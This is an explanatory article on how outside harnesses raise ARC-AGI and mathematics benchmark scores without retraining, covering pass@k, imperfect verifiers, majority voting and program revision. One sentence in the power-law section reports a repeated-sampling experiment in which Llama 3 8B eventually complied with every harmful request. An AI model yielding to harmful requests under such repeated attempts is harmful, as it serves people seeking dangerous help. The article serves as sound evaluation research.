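# Raising AI Scores on Abstract Reasoning and Mathematics Benchmarks Without Retraining the Model

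## What is being compared when the score rises and the model stays the same?

A large language model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems and a fixed way of marking them, depends partly on the software that sends the problems to the model and collects its replies. Outsiders can rewrite that software without changing the model, and on some tests of abstract reasoning and mathematics the score then rises by tens of percentage points. An early example comes from ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reported a score of 5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o when it answered the puzzles directly. It reported 43% for a system in which Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had GPT-4o write many short programs for each puzzle and kept those that worked on the puzzle's solved examples. Both scores come from the same 100 puzzles, which ARC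 Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, keeps private.

GPT-4o's weights, the numbers set by training, did not change between the two tests, so the other 38 points came from something else, and people disagree about what. Greenblatt (2024) argued in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* that a few thousand programs would almost never include a right one unless the model had learned something from the examples it was shown. François Chollet, who created the puzzles, had denied that language models learn this way. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) compared the gain from extra programs to the gain that any brute-force search gets from extra computing.

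### The ARC puzzles

An ARC task starts with a few solved examples, which ARC Prize calls demonstration pairs. Each pair consists of an input grid and the output grid that a hidden rule produces from it. The test-taker has to work out the rule and then draw the output for a new input. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, with ten colours, and the median task has three demonstration pairs. The test-taker gets two attempts at each test grid. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, that only an exact match counts, so a single wrong cell makes an answer incorrect.

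Here is a small invented task, in which digits stand for colours and 0 for an empty cell:

```
            input      output

Pair 1      0 2 0      0 0 0
            0 0 0      0 0 0
            0 0 0      0 2 0

Pair 2      0 0 0      0 0 0
            3 0 0      0 0 0
            0 0 0      3 0 0

Test        5 0 0        ?
            0 0 4
            0 0 0
```

Pair 1 fits at least two rules: "turn the grid upside down" and "let every coloured cell fall to the bottom of its column". Pair 2 eliminates the first rule, because turning that grid over would leave the 3 where it was. Under the falling rule, the test output has 5 0 4 in its bottom row and nothing above. A solver who looked only at pair 1 and turned the test grid over would score zero, despite getting seven of the nine cells right.

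Real tasks are harder than this one but require no more outside knowledge. Chollet designed them to need no language or facts about the world, only notions that small children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry. Each task follows its own rule, so memorised solutions should not help.

Memorisation is also why the tasks are split into sets. Anyone can download the public tasks, and their answers may end up in a model's training data. ARC Prize does not publish the semi-private tasks, but it does send them over the internet to companies' servers to test commercial models. According to its testing policy, ARC Prize requires those companies to agree not to retain the data, but it acknowledges that some leakage is still possible. ARC Prize uses the private tasks in its yearly competition, where entries run offline. Models that run only on their owners' servers, such as GPT-4o, cannot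 enter, so their scores on withheld tasks come from the semi-private set.

The benchmark has gone through three versions:

| | ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | ARC-AGI-3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Grid puzzles | Grid puzzles with more rules and steps | Interactive games |
| Public test set | 400 tasks | 120 tasks | 25 games |
| Semi-private set | 100 tasks | 120 tasks | 55 games |
| Private set | 100 tasks | 120 tasks | 55 games |
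| Basis of the score | Exact answers | Exact answers | Actions used, relative to humans |

ARC-AGI-1 had weaknesses that affect harness results. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, found that the entries to the 2020 competition, most of which searched blindly through combinations of hand-written operations, together solved 49% of the private tasks. The public tasks were also easier than the private ones. For the second version, the designers kept the format and wrote tasks in which several rules interact, or in which each step depends on the result of the last. They also tested the tasks on members of the public and divided the tasks into sets whose average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point. A task can ask for more than one output, and Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, counted 167 test grids in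 the 120 public tasks.

ARC-AGI-2 was much harder than ARC-AGI-1 for the models of the time. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3, at its medium setting, scored 53% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on those of ARC-AGI-2. By February 2026, according to Vahdati and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had passed 96% on ARC-AGI-1 and reached 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces static puzzles with games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and chooses from a handful of actions, without being told the controls or how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines the score for each level as (h/a)², where h is the number of actions in a human baseline and a is the number the AI system took, with a cap on very fast solutions. A system that takes 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 scores (10/100)², or 1%, for that level. Unfinished levels score zero,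 and later levels count for more than early ones. A system that finished every level with twice the human number of actions would therefore score 25%, so the percentage is not the share of games won. Reasoning, tool calls and retries inside the system do not count as actions, so a harness can use as many of them as its builder can pay for.

In its 2026 paper, ARC Prize described the public games as easier than the withheld ones, but in its current policy it calls them harder than the semi-private games and expects semi-private scores to be higher. Under either description the two sets differ in difficulty, so comparing scores across them is risky.

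### Two kinds of mathematics test

Some mathematics contests ask only for a number. According to its organiser, the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) gives strong school students three hours to answer 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A computer can mark the exam by checking each number against the correct one, and students get no marks for their reasoning.

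Other benchmarks require proofs. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has six problems over two days. Markers give each solution 0 to 7 points, for a maximum of 42. Only a complete and correct argument gets full marks, but partial progress can earn partial credit. The USA Mathematical Olympiad, to which the best AIME contestants advance, also consists of six proof problems.

The ways outside software can check an answer depend on the type of task. An ARC task includes solved examples, so software can test a program on them before submitting an answer. An AIME question has no such examples, but software can count how often a model arrives at the same number. A person or a model has to read proofs, because two correct proofs of one theorem may have almost no sentences in common. The math contests also have few problems, so each one counts for more. One AIME question is worth 6.7 percentage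 points and one olympiad problem 16.7, compared with 0.8 for a task in the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2. Score increases of the same size can therefore rest on very different amounts of evidence.

### The model and the software around it

A harness is the software around a model that prompts it, runs its code, stores its notes, and checks and selects its answers. Late in 2025, ARC Prize opened a leaderboard category for harnesses that outsiders build on commercial models. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes these harnesses as improvements at the application layer. A frozen model is a released model whose weights are the same for both scores being compared. The baseline score is the one reported for that model through its ordinary interface, without the harness.

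Even a score taken "before the harness" depends on some software around the model, because something has to write the prompt and read the reply. For its baselines on the first two versions of ARC-AGI, ARC Prize sends the model the task and takes back a grid, with no code execution or other tools unless it declares them. Its 2024 post on o1 described the aim as measuring the bare model, as far as possible, "without layering on any optimization". OpenAI has said of ARC-AGI-3 that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. A company can also build a harness into its product. The ARC Prize Foundation gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. Outside researchers first used it with GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into the model it sold as o1. A baseline for a recent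 model may therefore already include search that an outsider would have had to add in 2024.

A harness adds four operations, all of which Greenblatt's system used. First, the harness can make more attempts by sending the same puzzle many times, since a model's replies vary from run to run. Second, it can execute code. For the invented puzzle, the model writes a program for "let every coloured cell fall" and a computer runs it, so the model does not have to place each cell itself. Third, it can verify and select by running every candidate program on the two demonstration pairs and discarding the one that turns the grid over. Fourth, it can ask for a revision by showing the model what its failed program produced beside the correct output.

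The operations depend on one another. Generating a thousand attempts on ARC-AGI-1 is of little use without a way to choose which to submit, because the rules accept only two answers. Selection does not always involve checking. A majority vote submits the most frequent answer without checking whether it is correct, so if a model makes the same mistake most of the time, the vote returns that mistake.

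Fine-tuning is a different method because it continues a model's training on new examples, which changes the weights. One form of it, test-time training, happens during the test and is easy to confuse with a harness. The software generates variations on a single puzzle's demonstration pairs, trains the model briefly on the result, and has the altered model answer. Chollet and colleagues describe the effect in their 2024 report as a different variant of the model for each task. The ARChitects team won that year's competition this way with 53.5% on the private tasks, but that score is little evidence of what a frozen model can do.

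In their report on the 2025 competition, Chollet and colleagues use "refinement loop" for any cycle that uses feedback to improve a solution to one task, whether the cycle rewrites a program or adjusts weights. One prize-winning system, SOAR, does both by searching for programs with a language model and then fine-tuning the model on the records of its own search. Here the term covers only loops that leave the weights unchanged.

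### What else can differ between two scores

Two scores may not be comparable even when they come from the same weights, and models with the same name can have different weights. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 and reported rounded scores of 76% and 88% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI later confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was not the version ARC Prize had tested. The 53% score for o3 at medium effort is from the released version. The preview had trained on three quarters of the public training tasks.

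The preview's two scores differ in the number of attempts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) lists 75.7% with six samples per task, at about $26 a task, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, at $4,560 a task. The model and the puzzles were the same, but scoring about 12 points higher cost about 175 times as much per task. Chollet and colleagues had concluded earlier that year that, in general, a system that searches can always score higher with more computing, so a score reflects both the method and its computing budget.

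Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers, can matter even more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports scores of 17.5% for that model at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort, in the same harness. The score did not rise steadily with effort, since the model scored 35.2% with the setting at "none". Anyone who compares a harness at high effort with a baseline at low effort will credit the harness with points that the change in effort might have produced.

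The choice of test set can also add several points. With six samples per task, the o3 preview scored 82.8% on the public tasks, seven points above its semi-private result. A system by Ekin Akyürek and colleagues that used test-time training scored 62.8% on the public tasks and 47.5% on the semi-private ones, a 15-point gap. ARC Prize now verifies an outside system's score only if its public and semi-private results are within ten points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, three on ARC-AGI-2 and fifteen on ARC-AGI-3. Chance also affects scores. ARC Prize reports a single run rather than an average, and on 100 tasks a score near 50% has a standard error of about five points.

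The comparison between 5% and 43% is sound in some of these respects, because the test set is the same and the 38-point difference is far larger than chance would explain. ARC Prize labels the 5% as the result of a single attempt, while the rules permit two, but the number of final guesses probably matters little. In Greenblatt's own test on 100 public tasks, his system scored 50% with three guesses and 48% with two. However, the 38 points reflect the combined effect of several other differences. Unlike the baseline, Greenblatt's system could run code. It also used long prompts with worked examples that he had written by hand, and the leaderboard rules let an entry spend up to $10,000 on calls to commercial models.

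## How far can repeated attempts go, with and without a reliable verifier?

Greenblatt's system had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each ARC task, according to ARC Prize. The possible gain in score from so many attempts depends on how likely at least one is to be right and how reliably the harness selects a right one.

### The chance that at least one attempt is right

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

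pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers average this over a benchmark's problems to get the share with at least one correct answer in k attempts.

If a model writes a correct program once in 1,000 attempts on average, 2,048 attempts have an 87% chance of including at least one correct program. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the chance drops to 18.5%. Both figures assume that the attempts vary, which happens when the model chooses its words partly at random, and that no attempt influences another. The calculation therefore does not apply to refinement loops.

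In practice nobody knows p, and researchers have to estimate pass@k from samples. The obvious method is to draw n samples, count the c correct ones and put c/n into the formula in place of p. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that this gives consistently low results. The formula's curve flattens as p grows, so overestimating p adds less to pass@k than underestimating it by the same amount takes away. The paper's estimator avoids the problem:

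pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct sample. If one of ten samples is correct and k is 5, half of the possible groups of five include it, so the estimate is 50%. Putting 1/10 into the first formula gives 41%. The estimator is unbiased, meaning its errors average to zero over many repetitions of the experiment, but it needs at least k samples per problem.

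### Why a benchmark's average rises slowly

A single problem goes from mostly unsolved to almost certainly solved over a fairly narrow range of k. With p = 0.01, ten attempts succeed 10% of the time, 100 attempts 63% and 1,000 attempts almost always. A benchmark's average climbs more gradually because its problems differ in difficulty. Take an invented benchmark in which a fifth of the problems have p = 0.1, a fifth have p = 0.01, and so on down to p = 0.00001:

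| Attempts per problem | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@k | 2% | 15% | 35% | 55% | 75% |

After the first few attempts, each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 20 points. ARC Prize noted the same pattern in Greenblatt's results, where accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of programs. It expected this to continue as long as an external verifier could recognise the answer, but estimated that beating ARC-AGI-1 this way would take more than 100 million programs per task.

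If the chance p of solving a problem in one attempt is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems, the average of (1 − p)^k, the expected share unsolved after k attempts, is 1/(k + 1). Ten times as many attempts then leave about a tenth as many problems unsolved. Real benchmarks often have more problems near p = 0. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proves, under mild conditions, that for large k the unsolved share shrinks in proportion to k^(−b) exactly when the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1). With b = 0.5, ten times as many attempts cut the unsolved share only by a factor of about three.

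The team checked this on 128 problems from MATH, a set of mathematics questions with short final answers, using a family of small models called Pythia. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, as the formula for pass@k predicts, while the average failure rate over all problems fell much more slowly. The explanation also fits an exception, found in an experiment on getting models to comply with harmful requests. Llama 3 8B complied with every request within the permitted number of attempts, and because there was no group of very hard cases, its average success rate rose faster than the slow rule predicts.

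The distribution of p can also be used to forecast pass@k without drawing all the samples. In tests on synthetic data, Schaeffer and colleagues matched the accuracy of ordinary curve-fitting with 100 to 10,000 times less compute. *Efficient Prediction of pass@𝑘 Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) made forecasts from 10,000 samples in total and reported that its estimator came far closer than earlier methods to the values measured with 10,000 samples per problem.

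### What up to 10,000 attempts achieved

Much of this work builds on an experiment by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*. They drew up to 10,000 independent samples per problem on four sets of mathematics, proof and programming problems. On a fifth set, SWE-bench Lite, which asks a model to fix reported faults in real software, they stopped at 250. They measured pass@k, which they call coverage:

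| Problem set | Model | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| CodeContests (competitive programming) | Gemma-2B | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| MATH | Pythia-160M | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |

A weaker model with 250 attempts per issue solved more of SWE-bench Lite than the best single-attempt system at the time, which scored 43%. Repeated sampling could also save money. With the same software around each model, five attempts per issue from the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue solved 24% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

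These results are for models from 2024 and earlier, and they assume perfect selection. A problem counted as solved if any attempt passed the benchmark's tests or matched its answer key, neither of which an outside harness normally has. The 56% on SWE-bench Lite is therefore what a harness would score if it could run the official tests on all 250 candidates and submit one that passed.

A high pass@k also becomes less impressive as k grows. Brown and colleagues note that any model that gives every possible text some chance of appearing would solve every problem given unlimited samples. Researchers who use pass@k to compare models before and after reinforcement learning therefore have to decide how large k can get before pass@k no longer reflects ability.

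### How often guessing works

On some tests, random guessing can score well with a limited number of attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a uniform random guess is right with probability 0.001. At least one of 1,024 such guesses is right with probability 1 − 0.999^1024, so a random-number generator would have a pass@1,024 of about 64% on the AIME, or nine or ten of the 15 questions. It would still do badly if it had to submit one answer per question, because the right answer would be no more likely than any other number to appear most often among its guesses.

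Random guessing is far less useful on ARC. A 3-by-3 grid in ten colours can be filled in a billion ways, so 1,024 random grids would include the right one about once in a million tasks. But a system that has worked out everything except the colour of one object has at most ten options left, and a few extra attempts will often find the right one.

Guessing may have produced much of Pythia-160M's 57% on MATH. The model has only 160 million parameters, and a sample counted as correct if its final answer matched, whatever the reasoning. All the Pythia models scored zero on CodeContests even with 10,000 samples, and there a lucky guess would have to be a working program. This contrast is consistent with guessing on MATH, but also with the paper's suggestion that Pythia's training data included less code.

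Brown and colleagues tested the guessing explanation directly on a stronger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They read 105 of its solutions that reached the official answer on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and found valid reasoning in 96. On the five problems that the model got right at most 10% of the time, 11 of 15 solutions were valid, and three of the four invalid ones were for a problem whose official answer was wrong. Guessing therefore explains little of this model's result on GSM8K, but the check doesn't show whether the same holds for weaker models or harder questions.

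### When wrong answers pass the check

If a verifier accepts every right answer and no wrong ones, the score equals pass@k. A formal proof checker, which tests each step of a proof written in a computer language, comes close to that. Demonstration pairs are less reliable because a wrong rule can fit them. In the invented task, for example, turning the grid over fitted the first pair.

Let q be the probability that a wrong program passes the check, and assume that right programs always pass. Each sample is then a right survivor with probability p and a false accept with probability q(1 − p). If the harness submits one survivor at random, the submission is right with probability

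p / (p + q(1 − p))

The number of samples, k, does not appear in this expression. More samples make it more likely that something survives, but they do not change the mix of right and wrong among the survivors. With q = 0.001, the results are:

| p | pass@2,048 | Submission right, 2,048 samples | Submission right, unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 91% | 91% |
| 0.001 | 87% | 49% | 50% |
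| 0.0001 | 18.5% | 8% | 9% |

An imperfect verifier limits the gains from repeated attempts most on the hardest problems, which also need the most samples. A verifier that accepts one in a thousand wrong programs would be adequate for a model that is right 1% of the time. For a model that is right once in 10,000 attempts, the same verifier accepts about ten wrong programs for every right one.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), first circulated as *Inference Scaling fLaws*, measured this ceiling on two sets of short programming exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. Each exercise comes with a few unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check the output. Extended versions of both sets add many more tests. The team used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to decide which programs were correct. One exercise asked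 for the positive numbers in a list, and a program that dropped the decimal part of every number passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

Weaker models more often produced wrong solutions that passed the tests. This limited the accuracy of several of them so much that even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. The finding that a weak model with many samples can overtake a strong one therefore holds only when the verifier is good enough, and weaker models need better verifiers. Exercises with poor tests accounted for most of the effect, so its size depends heavily on test quality.

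The paper also explains why later attempts are riskier than earlier ones, even though the model does not change. In its simplified example, which uses values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of tasks are easy (p = 0.87) and 42% are hard (p = 0.13). The verifier accepts a quarter of incorrect programs.

The first attempt is quite likely to succeed, but if the verifier rejects it, the task is probably hard. The chance that the task is easy drops from 58% to 17% after one rejection and to 3% after two. By the third attempt, a false accept (21%) is more likely than a right answer (15%). With unlimited attempts, pass@k would approach 100%, but the harness gets about 72% of tasks right, compared with 56% for a single attempt without a verifier.

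Stroebl and colleagues conclude that the best number of attempts is often below ten, but this does not carry over to ARC or the AIME because it assumes that wrong answers do harm, as faulty software does. When the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the reward for a right one, the best number was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. ARC and the AIME give zero for both a wrong answer and no answer, so although the ceiling still applies, a harness loses no points by continuing until some program passes.

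How a benchmark is scored determines whether it reveals false accepts. The team points out that they would have missed the gaps they found if they had used the original tests both to filter the programs and to score them. ARC Prize scores the output for a new grid, so a program that fits the demonstration pairs but follows the wrong rule counts as an error.

Verifiers also reject correct answers. Brown and colleagues ran known correct solutions to 122 CodeContests problems through the official tests, and 35 of the problems had at least one correct solution that failed. These errors matter less when a harness can keep sampling, because they act like a lower success rate per attempt, and another correct answer may pass. A language model that checks proofs written in ordinary prose can both accept wrong proofs and reject correct ones.

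### When a majority vote helps

A random choice among the survivors ignores how often each answer appears. All correct programs for an ARC task produce the same output for the test grid, while wrong programs may produce many different ones. Suppose again that p and q are both 0.001, and that the false accepts are divided evenly among ten wrong outputs. In 20,000 samples, about 20 programs would agree on the correct grid and about two on each wrong one. A majority vote would almost always choose correctly, while a random choice would be right half the time. With 2,048 samples, only about two correct programs and two wrong ones would survive, too few for a reliable vote.

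As the number of votes grows, the winner settles on the answer the model is most likely to give. The right answer therefore has to be more common than any single wrong answer, but it doesn't need more than half of the votes. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, with the rest spread across many other wrong answers. A vote of 100 samples is then right nearly 90% of the time, and a vote of 1,000 is almost always right. If the two percentages are swapped, accuracy falls from 30% with one sample to just over 10% with 100 and almost zero with 1,000.

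Voting raises a benchmark score only up to the share of problems on which the right answer is the most common. If voting quickly improves results on some problems and slowly worsens them on others, the average score can rise and then fall as attempts are added. Stroebl and colleagues list this among the method's known limits.

Brown and colleagues observed the plateau on MATH. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised pass@k from 82.9% to 98.4%. The team tried three ways of choosing one answer: a majority vote, a reward model (a separate model trained to score answers), and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%. For more than half of the problems, the 10,000 samples included the right answer, but these methods did not select it.

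On ARC, a vote among surviving programs goes wrong when several share the same plausible mistake. Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, describe a task that asks for a border around nested shapes, with a thickness that depends on the size of the innermost shape. An arithmetic formula based on the gap between the shapes and on their colour codes, with an exception for single cells, gives the correct thickness on all five demonstration pairs but gives five instead of four on the test grid.

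In one run, four of five programs used a formula that produced the wrong grid, and one used the right rule. All five fitted every example pair, so the verifier could not distinguish them, and a majority vote would have chosen the wrong grid. The harness merged programs that predicted the same output, which left two grids, and submitted both as its two permitted answers. This works only if few distinct outputs remain, because merging discards the count of programs behind each one.

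Such cases had little effect on that study's overall score. Moghe and Chin had the open-weight model DeepSeek V3.2 produce five candidate programs for each of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. In the simpler of their two multi-step harnesses, a program picked at random from the five was right 46.4% of the time. Ranking the programs by how well they fitted the demonstration pairs, merging duplicates and submitting two answers solved 57.5% of the tasks. That was about 95% of the tasks for which at least one of the five programs was right, so better selection could have added only about three points. On most tasks, either most of the candidates were right or none were, so a harness limited to five had more to gain from finding different rules than from choosing more carefully. The result is weaker evidence about harnesses that draw thousands of programs, where right answers can be much rarer and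 false accepts have many more chances to appear.

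## How did writing and running programs raise scores on ARC-AGI-1?

In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, Jeremy Berman (2024) explains that he had a model write Python functions instead of grids because a harness can test a function on an ARC task's demonstration pairs. If the model draws the test grid directly, the harness has no correct answer to check it against. Greenblatt had already used program sampling, which means asking a model for many such functions and keeping those that are correct on the demonstration pairs.

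### One task, step by step

Greenblatt's harness gives GPT-4o text versions of each grid as well as an image, because the model reads grids badly from images. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, he reports that it could not read off the colours of cells in images of grids larger than 12 by 12 and was already quite bad at 8 by 8. When the input and output are the same size, the text gives every cell a spreadsheet coordinate, groups touching cells of one colour into shapes, and lists the cells that change. For pair 1 of the invented task in which coloured cells fall, the text would list B1 changing from 2 to 0 and B3 from 0 to 2.

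In the prompt, Greenblatt then told the model to work out the rule in words, plan how to code it, and write a Python function. His handwritten examples came in two sets, one for tasks where the grid changes size and one for the rest. The whole prompt was usually about 30,000 tokens long. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

The harness runs each function on the demonstration inputs and discards any that crash or produce a wrong cell. Running a short function takes almost no compute compared with a call to the model, and the function gives the same output every time. The harness then runs the remaining functions on the test input and takes a majority vote among their outputs.

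Since the median task has only three demonstration pairs, the check is weak as well as cheap. This function passes both pairs of the falling task:

```python
def transform(grid):
    height, width = len(grid), len(grid[0])
    out = [[0] * width for _ in range(height)]
    for r in range(height):
        for c in range(width):
            if grid[r][c] != 0:
                out[height - 1][c] = grid[r][c]
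                return out
```

The function looks for a coloured cell, copies it to the bottom row and stops. Each demonstration input has only one coloured cell, so stopping there still gives the correct output. The test grid has two, so the function returns a bottom row of 5 0 0 instead of 5 0 4.

Moving the last line out of both loops fixes the answer. The new function still doesn't follow the falling rule exactly, because if one column held two coloured cells, the second would overwrite the first instead of landing on top of it. No grid in this task has such a column, so ARC would mark the answer as correct.

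Greenblatt also used knowledge of the benchmark to select programs. No ARC task has a test output identical to its input, so his harness rejected programs that left the test grid unchanged. This mattered when too few programs fitted every example pair and the harness had to use some that almost fitted. On a task where only a few cells change, a program that returns its input unchanged can get most cells right.

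### What revision added to Greenblatt's system

In Greenblatt's own test on 100 public tasks, GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 programs per task from scratch and about 3,000 as revisions. For the revisions, the harness chose the 12 failed programs whose outputs were closest to the correct ones and showed GPT-4o their mistakes. It skipped this step for tasks where at least 32 programs already fit the example pairs.

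| Method | Programs per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| First version of the prompt | 1,024 | 25% |
| Best version of the prompt | 1,024 | 30% |
| Best version of the prompt | 2,048 | 34% |
| Four versions together | 5,120 | 37% |
| Four versions together, with revision | about 8,160 | 50% |

Doubling the number of programs from the best prompt added about three points. At that rate, writing another 3,000 programs from scratch would have raised the score from 37% to only about 39%, while revising programs raised it to 50%. Greenblatt was surprised by how much revision helped. He estimated that, without revision, his best prompt would have needed 100,000 programs per task to reach 50%, and his first prompt 1.5 million. Both estimates are rough because he extended a fitted line far beyond the number of programs he ran.

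Greenblatt's 43% on the semi-private tasks came from a smaller run, with 2,048 programs per task instead of about 8,000. GPT-4o alone also did worse on those tasks, scoring 5% against 9% on the public ones, according to ARC Prize. One worry about the public result was that GPT-4o might have seen the public tasks in training, but the smaller number of programs is enough to explain Greenblatt's lower semi-private score, at least if the rule of three points per halving also holds for a system with revision. Halving the number of programs twice would then lower his public score of 48%, with two guesses, to about 42%.

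### Breeding programs over several generations

Greenblatt's harness revised a program once. Berman's 2024 harness, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also revised the revised programs, imitating biological evolution. It ranked programs first by how many demonstration pairs they reproduced, and then by how many cells they got right in the other pairs. On the falling task, a program that turns the grid over reproduces pair 1 and gets seven of nine cells right on pair 2. A program that returns an empty grid gets eight of nine cells right on each pair but reproduces neither, so it would rank lower.

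The model first writes 50 programs, and if none fits every pair, it writes 200 more. The harness then picks the ten best programs and asks the model for ten revisions of each. In each of two further rounds, it picks the five best and asks for five revisions of each. The process stops early if a program fits all the pairs. Otherwise, the harness submits the outputs of the two best programs that give different grids. A task can use up to 500 programs.

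Keeping only the highest-scoring programs can discard useful ideas. Berman gives the example of a task with three pairs, where 30 programs solve the first two and only one solves the third. Keeping the top ten would lose the only program that contains the missing part of the rule. He therefore ran a second series of revisions in parallel, using prompts that show the model several parent programs, chosen so that every pair has a parent that handles it well. These prompts are longer and cost more, and Berman found that models attend less closely to long prompts, so he also kept the series with single-parent prompts.

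ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives Berman's verified score as 53.6% on the semi-private tasks, against 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet "out of the box", a gain of 39.6 points. The two scores may have come from models with different weights, because ARC Prize published the 14% in September 2024 and Berman, who posted his result that December, wrote that he found the latest version of the model to be the best.

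Berman ran one larger experiment to test whether using several generations helped. He gave the model 200 calls on each of 60 training tasks. A single generation of 200 programs solved 42 tasks, and four generations of 50 solved 45. The difference of three tasks could easily be due to chance.

Berman also points out that 19 of the 45 solutions came from the second generation or later, but new programs written from scratch might have solved almost as many tasks. The first 50 programs solved the other 26. If the first 50 programs in the single-generation run did about as well, its other 150 solved about 16 more, compared with 19 for the 150 revisions. Revision helped much more in Greenblatt's test, perhaps because his tasks were harder and he had already generated 5,000 programs per task, so more programs from scratch added little.

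### Carrying programs over from earlier tasks

Greenblatt's and Berman's harnesses start every task from scratch. Eric Pang, who built on Berman's work, objected that they have to rediscover each idea every time they need it. He argued that a system that has worked out gravity in one task should be able to use it in the next. *arc_agi* (Pang, 2025) describes a harness that keeps a library of programs and shows the model the most promising ones.

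The idea comes from DreamCoder, a 2020 system that solves problems by combining small functions and adds useful new ones to its library. Its users have to write the initial functions by hand. An earlier attempt to apply it to ARC started with 77 handwritten functions and solved 4.5% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Pang's library starts empty, and a language model writes everything in it.

To fill the library, Pang ran the harness once through the 1,000 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-2, asking for one program per task. This produced only 538 programs because some calls timed out or returned invalid code. For each new task, the harness runs every program in the library on the demonstration pairs and scores it by how many pairs it solves completely and how many cells it gets right, much as Berman's does. It draws two programs at random, favouring those with high scores, and puts them in the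 prompt along with the differences between their outputs and the correct ones. The model writes five new programs, and the best of them joins the library. The harness goes through all the tasks twice, for a total of ten calls per task.

The library stores whole programs, whereas DreamCoder extracts shared building blocks. Some of the stored programs never solved the task they were written for, but a partly correct program can still be a useful starting point. The library also grows during the test, so the answer to one task can depend on the tasks before it.

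With Grok-4, a reasoning model from xAI, the harness scored 77.1% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and Pang reports 66.7% for Grok-4 alone. On ARC-AGI-2, the scores were 26.0% with the harness and 16.0% without it. The 10.4-point difference on ARC-AGI-1 would have a standard error of about six points if the two scores were independent. Both scores come from the same tasks, so the uncertainty is probably smaller, and the similar gain on ARC-AGI-2 makes luck a less likely explanation. The harness also gave the model ten attempts and a check on each, so these scores can't be used to determine how much the library contributed.

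### English in place of Python

Berman's second harness also uses Grok-4, but it evolves plain-English instructions instead of Python programs. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* (2025), he argues that the rules in ARC-AGI-2 often depend on context in ways that make Python code long and fragile. An instruction such as "repair the damaged part of the pattern" is easy to write, but a program that does the same has to define what a pattern is and which part is damaged.

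Grok-4 first writes 30 sets of instructions for a task. Separate calls to the same model, which Berman calls subagents, follow each set on the demonstration inputs, and the harness scores the resulting grids against the known outputs. If no set reproduces every output, the model revises each of the five best. If the revisions also fail, the model receives the five best sets together and writes five new ones that combine them, for a maximum of 40 sets.

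Checking a set of instructions takes more compute than running a Python program because a model has to carry out the instructions. With three demonstration pairs, testing 40 sets can require Grok-4 to produce 120 grids, in addition to the calls that write the instructions.

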